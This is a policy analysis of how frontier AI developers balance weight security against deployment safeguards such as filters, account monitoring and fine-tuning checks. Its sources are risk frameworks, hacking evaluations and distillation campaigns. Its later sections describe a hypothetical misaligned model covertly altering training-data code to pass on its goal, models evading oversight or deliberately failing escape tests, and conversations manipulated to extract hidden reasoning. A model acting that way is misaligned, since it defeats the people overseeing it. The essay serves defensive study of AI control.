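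Under plausible numbers, jailbreaks expose a model to misuse for longer than theft does. Suppose people find four universal jailbreaks a year and Anthropic takes two weeks to fix each one. The product is then open to misuse for eight weeks a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a leak that keeps an unguarded model public for the whole year. That adds about half a week a year on average. But if Anthropic fixed each jailbreak within a day, each route would account for about four days. This reason for tolerating theft therefore weakens as Anthropic's filters and repairs improve.

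The calculation also treats a week of access through a jailbreak as equal to a week with stolen weights. A novice who needs months of help from a jailbroken model loses access whenever the company fixes the jailbreak, and may lose the account too. With stolen weights, the novice can keep asking until the project works or fails for some other reason.

Anthropic's other argument, that few employees could steal the model, depends on how many employees have access. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and a leak would give 1,000 would-be misusers access. Filters that let through 1 percent of those misusers would allow 10 harmful accesses a year.

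| Employees with access | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected harmful accesses from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 |
| 500 | 4.9% | 49 |

With these invented numbers, employee leaks matter more than filter failures once about 100 people have access. The table shows that Anthropic left out the number others would need to judge its argument, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

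Insiders may also be more likely than spies to publish what they take, for instance because they hold a grudge or believe strongly in open software. Anthropic therefore excluded some of the people most able to cause the mass access it was worried about.

In practice, though, Anthropic had not stopped defending against them. Its ASL-3 protections include a two-person rule for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data, which make theft harder for a lone employee regardless of the footnote. Anthropic also said it would keep strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. The amendment removed the company's obligation to show that those protections were good enough, so its timing was more troubling than its likely effect on security.

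### When the model helps experts or states

The case for putting deployment safeguards first assumes that the users have few resources and little training. It fails when a model mainly helps people who already have laboratories, money and training.

In 2025, Anthropic had a second weapons threshold, which a model would cross by helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed biological weapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards for both security and deployment. Its ASL-3 standard left out targeted attacks by states because they would gain little from the model. That reason cannot apply to a model that substantially helps a state's weapons program.

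Filters are also less useful against experts, who can present themselves as legitimate scientists and whose questions resemble those of vaccine researchers. A novice may need every step explained, but an expert may need help with only a few hard problems, which gives the developer fewer chances to notice the misuse.

Anthropic makes the same division in version 3.4 of its policy, between "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. For non-novel weapons, the main concern is still people with basic technical training. Anthropic recommends that developers have misuse safeguards that people cannot reliably and sustainably jailbreak, but it expects developers to need only precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. The wording is similar to that of the ASL-2 Security Standard in version 2.2, which had to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic plans to go beyond its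 own recommendation by maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

A model crosses the novel weapons threshold if it can replace the top specialist a well-resourced team now needs to develop a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Perhaps a few hundred people have that level of expertise. The team might, for instance, have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs.

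Here Anthropic recommends security and deployment safeguards strict enough that even well-funded teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying it. The security side would probably need to be close to SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers. A team with a few million dollars falls between the budgets RAND gives for OC3 and OC4, so SL3 might not be enough even if no state were interested in the model.

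Anthropic's own plans for novel weapons are less demanding than its recommendation. The company will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying paths to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It doesn't promise stronger security for the weights, even though theft becomes much more dangerous at this threshold.

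A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory tools, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt prevents the model from becoming more capable, but its existing weights still need protection from theft.

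Google has no equivalent threshold. Its weapons threshold concerns low- to medium-resourced attackers, so a model that helped only a well-funded state program would not cross it.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because a novice with better instructions would still lack the fissile material. In 2025, OpenAI stopped treating nuclear and radiological abilities as a main category, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. It still plans to prioritize research on nuclear risks, which it expects to be much more severe than radiological ones. A state that already had the material would probably gain more from a model than a novice would, so a future nuclear threshold would be a stronger reason for strict security than for strict filters.

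### Mass manipulation

Google also thinks the drawbacks of very strict security would be too great in the case of manipulation, but for different reasons. Its threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls this threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

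Google recommends SL2+ security for models capable of mass manipulation, the same level as for weapons. It argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so security that seriously slowed its research would not be worthwhile. Unlike for weapons, it does not claim that the likely misusers could not steal the model. That claim would be hard to support, since a government with a propaganda service would be an obvious user of mass manipulation and may also have skilled hackers.

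The slowness of the harm from mass manipulation and society's defenses against it are as good arguments against expensive deployment safeguards as against expensive security. The reason to favor deployment safeguards is that a developer can see how people use its product. A campaign run through the product needs a large number of messages, so the developer can look for patterns across accounts and close those accounts before the campaign has had much effect. A thief running the model privately would avoid this monitoring, but a propagandist has little reason to steal a model while renting one works, or while a free open-weight model is nearly as persuasive.

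Filters that judge one message at a time would be much less useful against mass manipulation than against weapons help. A message designed to manipulate voters can look the same as one from an honest campaign volunteer, and may even be true. Stricter deployment safeguards against manipulation would require closer monitoring of accounts over time, which intrudes more on customers' privacy than blocking a few dangerous subjects.

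OpenAI included persuasion among its framework's four risk areas in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which resembles Google's point about speed. OpenAI still forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It also helps steer C2PA, a group that develops ways to record where digital content came from.

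These are almost entirely deployment measures, but because they are outside the framework, OpenAI has no threshold at which it must strengthen them. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it considered the ability not yet well enough understood, although its usage policy prohibited using its models to spread misinformation.

Google's threshold at least gives it a reason to test for the ability before the harm is obvious. Its argument that the harm would be slow works only if someone is watching for it. Unlike a weapon attack, which is hard to miss, a gradual change in what people believe has many possible causes, so the public may not realize that a campaign contributed to it. The developer can see the accounts sending the messages, so it may be able to detect the campaign long before its targets do.

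## Hacking ability: a capability that strains both standards

Hacking ability is a reason for both strict security and strong filters, and it makes both harder to provide. By contrast, the ability to automate AI research is mainly a reason for strict security, and the ability to help novices make weapons is mainly a reason for strong filters.

Governments already employ hackers and would gain from a better tool, so a developer should closely guard the weights of a model that hacks well. People who protect computer systems need the same ability to find flaws before attackers do, so the developer should also give many of them access to the model. Hacking is also one way to steal weights, so such a model makes the thieves that the security standard has to stop more capable.

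Filters have trouble telling attackers from defenders because looking for a way into a system is an ordinary part of a defender's job. A classifier for biological weapons, by contrast, can allow most biology requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for mistakes in its setup. An intruder would have asked the models for much the same search. AISI found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

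### What the frameworks require

| Framework | Hacking ability | Security | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | SL2+ | Safety case before outside release |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | High security controls | Misuse safeguards before outside release, and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
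| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Not yet specified | Halt development until specified |

Anthropic's 2025 policy had no hacking threshold.

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that passes its hacking threshold. It still recommends only SL2+, because it expects automated defenses and changes in people's behavior to limit the damage after a theft. It therefore thinks higher security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation". Google does not claim, as it did for weapons, that the people who would benefit most from the model could not steal it, so its recommendation depends on society adapting quickly.

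Hacking is the only one of OpenAI's three categories that triggers all three kinds of protection at the High level. OpenAI worried that a model able to act for long periods without direction might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI's list of possible targets includes military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure.

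### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from broad release because hackers might misuse it, as Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* reported. It gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. At about the same time, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for wide release of its ordinary models, but wanted tighter controls on models trained to be more permissive about hacking.

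On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is gentler than a refusal because a customer whose harmless question triggers the safeguards still gets an answer, but a defender with a hard problem gets a worse answer. The US government may have intervened soon afterwards, though the evidence is thin. A single blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Fable and Mythos in June and a return in July with the government involved.

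By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from several companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, for vetted defenders.

When a developer can't judge a request, it can vet the customer instead. An established security company can easily prove who it is, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used free program may find it harder. Vetting also creates accounts worth stealing. A speaker quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* thought it was probably inevitable that adversaries would use stolen credentials or open-source models to carry out cheap attacks. A stolen account gives a hacker much of what stolen weights would, although the developer can close the account.

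### What OpenAI did about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had never published a Critical standard, so it had to work out the requirements when it already had the model.

It first tightened security by running tests in isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and adding encryption and other protections for the weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and planned to recommend security controls to the outside organizations that would test the model.

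Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still paused. Its new rules were meant to prevent a break-in at one part of the research system from alone giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28.

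On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, whereas the framework's Critical rule calls for a full halt. This may have satisfied the rule as written, because until September 1 OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it made the designation, the large training run had resumed. The pauses were costly, so the threshold had some effect. But within the same few weeks, OpenAI both set the requirements and judged whether it had met them, so outsiders had little chance to check either decision.

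The September 1 announcement also names only two routes to severe harm that the safeguards must cover: malicious users and unauthorized harmful actions by the model. It does not list theft of the weights, although the framework required security controls and a state would have good reason to steal Astra. OpenAI did strengthen its protection against theft, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and stricter access controls for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. These measures are sensible, but the announcements don't specify which attackers they should stop, so outsiders can't tell whether the new security is closer to RAND's SL3 or SL4.

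OpenAI gave more detail about deployment. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten against Astra would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. The test covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring add further obstacles. Accounts that look risky face stricter refusals and broader monitoring.

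The public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to do that work with the model, and planned to widen access to vetted defenders later. It expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability has limits, despite OpenAI's Critical rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how the model performed on challenges involving real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges and 39 percent on the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, which Irregular calls Elite.

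### The UK institute's test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of a more realistic test, using a simulated company network it had built called Zero Energy. The network had strong security controls, and security specialists had reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a route without human help.

| Model | Completed runs | Successful runs |
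|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All | None |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

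Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack with the public product. AISI had turned off the models' hacking safeguards, and no security team was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result shows what someone could do with a copy without safeguards against a well-built network that nobody is monitoring. AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

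Costs had fallen quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, small and weakly defended AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500, more than the $1,750 to $2,625 that a human expert would have charged. Less than eight months later, a success against a better-defended network cost about a twentieth as much. The comparison is rough because Bowley estimated the April costs and the two networks differ, but the harder network should have made the later attacks more expensive.

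Fixing jailbreaks also helps less against hackers than against weapons novices, because hacking attacks are fast and novices need months of help. In the two weeks a developer might take to fix a jailbreak, a hacker could make about 63 consecutive attempts, each as long as AISI's fastest run. Deployment safeguards against hacking therefore have to stop most misuse as it happens. But a single break-in usually does far less damage than a biological weapon, so a developer can tolerate more failures.

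### Do attacker classes based on budget still hold?

RAND based its attacker classes, which range from amateurs to top-priority state operations, on the assumption that skilled hacking requires skilled people. That was a reasonable way to link money to ability in 2024. At $168 an attempt, an OC1 budget of $1,000 pays for five attempts, an OC2 budget of $10,000 pays for 59, and an OC3 budget of $1 million pays for nearly 6,000.

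Most of those attempts would probably fail against an AI company with a security team. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the amateur would have about a 5 percent chance of getting in, the professional would have about a 45 percent chance, and the criminal group would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts against one company are not independent, because the defenders will notice some and fix the weaknesses they reveal. Even so, the calculation shows that cheap hacking most helps attackers who can afford many attempts.

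The model mainly replaces people and time, so it does not give an attacker everything that RAND's higher classes have. A criminal with $10,000 and a very good model still has no job inside the company, no spies to recruit employees, and no power to order a supplier to cooperate. RAND's classes therefore remain useful for describing what defenders may face, but the budgets and team sizes attached to them no longer predict which attackers can do what.

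Any new dollar figures would also go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, in terms of how long they would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

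It would be better to define each class by what its attackers can do and to test defenses against the best available models. OpenAI has started in that direction by investing in automated tests in which its own models attack its research systems.

RAND reserved hardware limits, such as a physical cap on outgoing data, for SL4 because state agencies know of secret software flaws. If a criminal group can rent or download a model that finds such flaws, then by the same reasoning those limits would belong at SL3 or lower.

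That depends on when criminals get an unguarded model that good. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. With the same lag, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the measured gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps, such as the one Mythos Preview made. If they do, developers will have less than the year or so that Dean estimates they need to move from security level 3 to level 5.

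Developers also have a defensive advantage, because they can use their strongest models on their own systems months before anyone else has them. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A company that uses its head start well might become harder to steal from even as attackers improve. But it must first secure the new model, and an intruder needs only one weakness that the company missed.

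### Does SL2+ survive?

Google's case for SL2+ assumes that defenders can adapt to a stolen hacking model, and there is some evidence that they are adapting. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

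Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so organizations with good basic security could have stopped many of these attacks. This supports Google's argument where the attackers are ordinary criminals.

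The evidence is less reassuring about a state that steals a model well ahead of any public one. The state could look for new flaws while defenders had only weaker tools, and it would probably keep the theft secret, so society could not adapt to it. Adaptation is also uneven. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

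Google's reason also covers only the harm after a theft, which better defenses elsewhere reduce. It leaves out the chance that a theft succeeds, which rises as hacking gets easier. Google defines SL2+ partly by the attackers it addresses, and it expects the measures at each level to change substantially. As those attackers get better tools, Google will have to do more to stay at the same level. If it kept only the measures it now gives as examples, protection would weaken under the same label.

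SL2+ is still defensible for a model that has just crossed Google's threshold, particularly if rivals already sell similar models, but it is much harder to defend for a model like Astra. Google has only one hacking threshold, so it would recommend the same security for a model that modestly helps criminals and for one that breaks into well-defended networks by itself. OpenAI has a second, higher threshold. Google allows itself to exceed the recommended level, and its research thresholds may require it to. A model as good at hacking as Astra is probably also good at programming, and Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress.

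## Where the two tracks depend on each other

The formula for harmful accesses adds up two routes, misuse of the product and theft of the weights. A company can often change one without affecting the other, but some ordinary business decisions, such as publishing a model or letting customers retrain it, affect both. Other harm takes neither route because it comes from the company's own staff or from the model itself.

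### Publishing the weights

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, so the formula's value for the chance of a leak becomes 100 percent. If 1,000 people want to misuse the model and the filters on the developer's website let through 1 percent of them, 10 people get through. After the release, all 1,000 can run a copy without those filters.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in a footnote to the red-teaming criterion of its ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It wrote that the tests might be difficult or impossible to pass for a model with released weights, because further training can probably remove safeguards easily. The developer would also fail the criteria on monitoring and fixing jailbreaks, because it wouldn't control the copies. The Deployment Standard sets no level of protection for the weights, but a developer could hardly meet it after releasing them.

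Google leaves more room for open releases, because its exception for those whose benefits outweigh the risks covers its AI research thresholds as well as its misuse thresholds. However, the exception applies only to the security condition. Google's deployment condition still covers any release outside the company, which presumably includes publishing the weights, so a model past a Critical Capability Level would still need a safety case.

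Google would have few arguments for that safety case. It could argue that other public models already offer the same ability, or that it had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But a determined group could train that knowledge back in, which weakens the second argument. To account for this, when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers are supposed to train the model further, as an attacker would, before judging how dangerous it is.

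Even a developer that intends to publish its model needs some security before release. If the model were stolen before testing was finished, the developer would lose control over whether to release it. An intruder who altered the file could also plant a hidden flaw in every copy that people download.

### Letting customers train the model

Some developers sell fine-tuning, a service in which a customer uploads example conversations and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The copy's weights stay on the developer's servers, but the training changes the weights that produce the model's refusals, just as a thief would change them in a stolen model.

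Fine-tuning is less dangerous than theft because the classifiers around the model still work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and the classifiers catch 95 percent of the rest, so 0.5 percent get through. If a customer trains away the refusals, 5 percent get through, ten times as many, even though the company's security is as good as before.

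Anthropic dealt with this in its ASL-2 Deployment Standard, which applied to its models before they came near the weapons threshold. It filters the uploaded examples for harmful material, then runs automatic tests on the fine-tuned model to see whether the training has weakened its safety behavior. The tests matter because examples that look harmless individually could still teach a model to comply with everything. Anthropic turns these protections off only in a very few low-risk cases involving company personnel, each negotiated separately.

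In the footnote about released weights, Anthropic gave the same warning about offering fine-tuning without such checks to customers it has no reason to trust. It also leaves a margin in its capability tests in case someone improves a model in the following months, either through the fine-tuning service or after stealing it. Similarly, launching fine-tuning for an existing OpenAI model can require a new safety assessment under the company's rules.

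Google's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorized modification of the weights, but a fine-tuning customer has permission to modify them. Only the deployment safeguards can limit what the customer does with that permission.

### A rival that learns from the answers

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can do it without permission by opening accounts, asking a very large number of questions and saving the replies.

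In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. If each reply had 750 words, or about 4 kilobytes, the replies would total about 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the weights. They would also leave as ordinary answers to customers, so a limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights would not stop them.

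MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth Chinese company, Alibaba, of the largest such campaign it knew of (Uren 2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a more targeted method. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering, which OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated their conversations with the model so that it reproduced the notes, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI traced the activity back to the first week of July. It blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but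 offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Earlier in September, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected similar US accusations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

The thieves, whoever they were, got something valuable without defeating the security around the weights. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on programming and security tasks and found that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. OpenAI now scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and if a customer edits an earlier message, it discards the reasoning that followed. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2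 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

At that rate, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 sets of notes instead of 540,000, so the fix should make this method far less useful. It doesn't stop a rival from collecting final answers. It also disadvantages honest customers, who O'Shei argues need to see the reasoning because it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

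Anthropic's ASL-2 Security Standard included a commitment to protect against distillation until October 2024, when Anthropic removed it because models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. Anthropic said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but it did not restore the commitment when it wrote the ASL-3 standards. Neither the security standard nor the deployment standard clearly covers a rival who copies Claude's programming ability, because the rival takes no weights and is not trying to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic detected the 2026 distillation campaigns, but its policy did not clearly require it to.

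How much dangerous capability leaks through distillation depends on the filters. A classifier that blocks answers about growing viruses also keeps them out of a rival's training data. No such filter exists for AI research, because the useful answers are ordinary engineering. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for AI research, the capability that best justifies strict security and light filters. A company that sells access to a research model can spend heavily on guarding the weights and still lose part of their value when rivals train on the model's answers.

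The copy may also be less safe than the original, because a rival copying a model's programming answers has no particular reason to copy its refusals. OpenAI has warned that covertly distilled models can lack important safeguards, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

Defenses against distillation mostly act on accounts, so they belong to the deployment track even though they protect the same thing as the security track. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to find customers who grade the model's replies, try to extract its reasoning or generate training data in bulk, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. US security agencies recommend that companies change the answers they give to suspected distillers and share information with each other, because a rival that loses its accounts at one developer can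 move to another.

### Someone else's data center

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, often by putting a copy of the weights in a data center that the cloud company runs. The cloud company's staff maintain the machines, and its systems may handle customer accounts, so the developer depends on it to meet both the security and the deployment standards.

Each additional host of a model is another place from which someone could steal it. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 1 percent at the developer, 1 percent at one partner and 5 percent at another. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 6.9 percent. Perfect security at the developer would lower it only to about 6 percent, while reducing the weaker partner's risk to 1 percent would lower it to about 3 percent.

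For deployment, a partner could run the model without the developer's classifiers, or fail to pass on signs of misuse. Splitting the traffic also makes a pattern of misuse harder to see. Anthropic found that Moonshot's distillation campaign was harder to recognize as a single operation because Moonshot had spread it over hundreds of accounts and several access routes.

Both of Anthropic's ASL-3 standards also have to hold in a partner's environment, and the officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts with deployment partners. This is sensible, but it works only if the developer can inspect the partner's systems or has enough bargaining power to insist on changes.

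A contract also can't bind a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. Such a law would cover hosts that have no agreement with the model's developer.

### Staff, and the model itself

Developers test versions of their models without the usual refusals. An employee who can use one has roughly what a thief would have after removing the safeguards, and so may not need to steal the weights or jailbreak the product.

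Security controls can limit who gets access to a model, but they don't show what an authorized person asks it. Product filters may not cover internal tools. The company therefore needs to log and monitor how its own staff use the model, which is a deployment safeguard applied inside the company.

Threats from the model itself are harder to catch. Suppose a company's model writes most of its code and has picked up a goal in training that nobody intended. An engineer asks it to repair the program that selects training data for the next model. The request is harmless, so a misuse classifier doesn't block it. The model repairs the program but also changes it to admit examples that will give the next model the same goal. No weights leave the company, so no security alarm goes off. Both standards have worked as designed, but the next model still has the unintended goal.

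In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had gained access to real organizations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### A third set of safeguards

The companies had expected a gap here. In 2024, Google listed misaligned AI as a risk that might require new components in its framework. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "currently" fell into two categories and that it expected to refine the policy for risks such as an AI system working against its operators' goals. By then, all three companies had begun to add requirements for the model itself.

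| Framework | Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in hacking |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Argument, with evidence, that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | When a model can automate an entry-level researcher |
| Google, version 3.1 | Review of the remaining risk from misalignment | For outside release and high-risk internal use, once a model passes a threshold for stealth or AI research |

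OpenAI gives the most detail. OpenAI lists five claims that a developer could use, alone or together, to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably catch harmful actions.
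- Its surroundings deny it the access it would need.

The last two claims draw on the existing tracks, since monitoring the model's actions resembles monitoring customers, and restricting its access resembles protecting the weights from an employee. The claims about values and instructions need a different kind of evidence, because they concern what the model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it.

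OpenAI also suggests ways to test these claims. Staff could train an agent to be as hostile as possible and see whether the monitors catch it. They could also test whether the model can get past a weaker version of the company's own security controls. If it can't, it probably can't get past the real ones either, although a model trying to escape might fail the easier test on purpose.

Google's threshold for stealth is lower than its thresholds for AI research. It applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control without further safeguards. Google then reviews the risk periodically and may, for example, monitor the model's written reasoning during high-risk internal work. It can also accept a model without strong safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.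 This is hard to judge for these models, because the ability to evade oversight could help a model hide such tendencies during testing.

For models that can automate AI research, Google uses the RAND security levels partly to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for such models and uses it because nothing better is available. A model inside the company doesn't fit RAND's attacker classes well, because it has no budget, already has a login and can work around the clock.

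These safeguards have to start before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. If OpenAI had counted only outside release as deployment, the monitoring requirement would have come too late.

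OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage. During research, the main task is to contain the model. During internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches its behavior closely. For outside release, it adds protection against misuse at scale. Arranging safeguards by stage suits a misaligned model better than separating protection against theft from protection against misuse by customers, because such a model can cause trouble at every stage.

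### The minimum each standard needs

A strict deployment standard needs enough security to keep its safeguards in force. The weights have to be safe from anyone likely to pass them on to the people the filters are meant to stop. The safeguards also need protection, because an intruder who can switch off a classifier, erase the logs or add a name to the list of trusted customers can misuse the product without copying the weights.

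Google recognized part of this dependence in its 2024 security and deployment levels. Deployment Level 2 listed Security Level 2 among its protections against improper use inside the company, and Deployment Level 3 called for "high security". Google dropped these cross-references along with the deployment levels.

For a model that mainly helps novices make weapons, the minimum security level is probably close to Google's SL2+, since SL2 does little about employees who could leak the weights or tamper with the filters. By the break-even rule, the company would need stronger security if its filters improved until a leak was the larger remaining risk.

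A strict security standard depends less on deployment controls, and the controls it needs differ from a weapons filter. If the company sells access to a model that can automate AI research, it needs to know who its customers are, limit how much each can extract, moderate fine-tuning and watch for distillation. It also can't publish the weights, and its partners need to apply the same rules. Internally, it needs safeguards against the model's own actions and records of how staff use the model.

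Keeping the model in-house removes the risks from customers' fine-tuning and distillation, though not the risks from staff and the model.

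## Anthropic's return to a single argument about risk

Some business decisions affect both security and deployment, and some threats fit neither category, so a developer has reason to judge all of its safeguards together. Anthropic moved in that direction with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. For models more dangerous than those Anthropic already protects, the policy no longer lists separate security and deployment standards. It instead recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

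### One claim about two routes

At three of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the recommended argument covers harm that people could cause "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the ways customers reach a model, such as a chat website.

| Threshold | Who must not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe | "or via theft of model weights" | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
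|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Included | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Attackers in general, including well-funded teams | Included | No stated expectation |
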